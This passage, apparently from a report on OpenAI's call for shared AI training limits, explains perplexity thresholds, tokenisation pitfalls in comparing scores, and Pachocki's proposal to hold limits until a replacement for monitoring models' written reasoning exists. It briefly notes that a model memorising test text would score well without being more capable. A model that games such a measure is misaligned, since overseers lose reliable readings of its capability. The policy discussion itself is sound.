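A lower value means better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an upgraded model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7, where a model typically assigns the correct fragment a probability of about 50 per cent. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

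Perplexity would need a common definition first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more fragments than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per fragment. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 37 per cent. A model that treats the word as a single fragment scores 1.0, while one that splits it in two scores 0.5 and looks far more advanced. Developers could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead and using the same test text. They would also need to keep that text out of training, since a model that had memorised it would score well without being more capable.

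Even a good measure of this kind would track how capable a model is, not how likely it is to cause harm. Pachocki proposes keeping each limit in place until researchers reach a stated milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He expects AI systems to help with that research, but thinks it would probably fall behind if they also sped up pretraining as much as they could.
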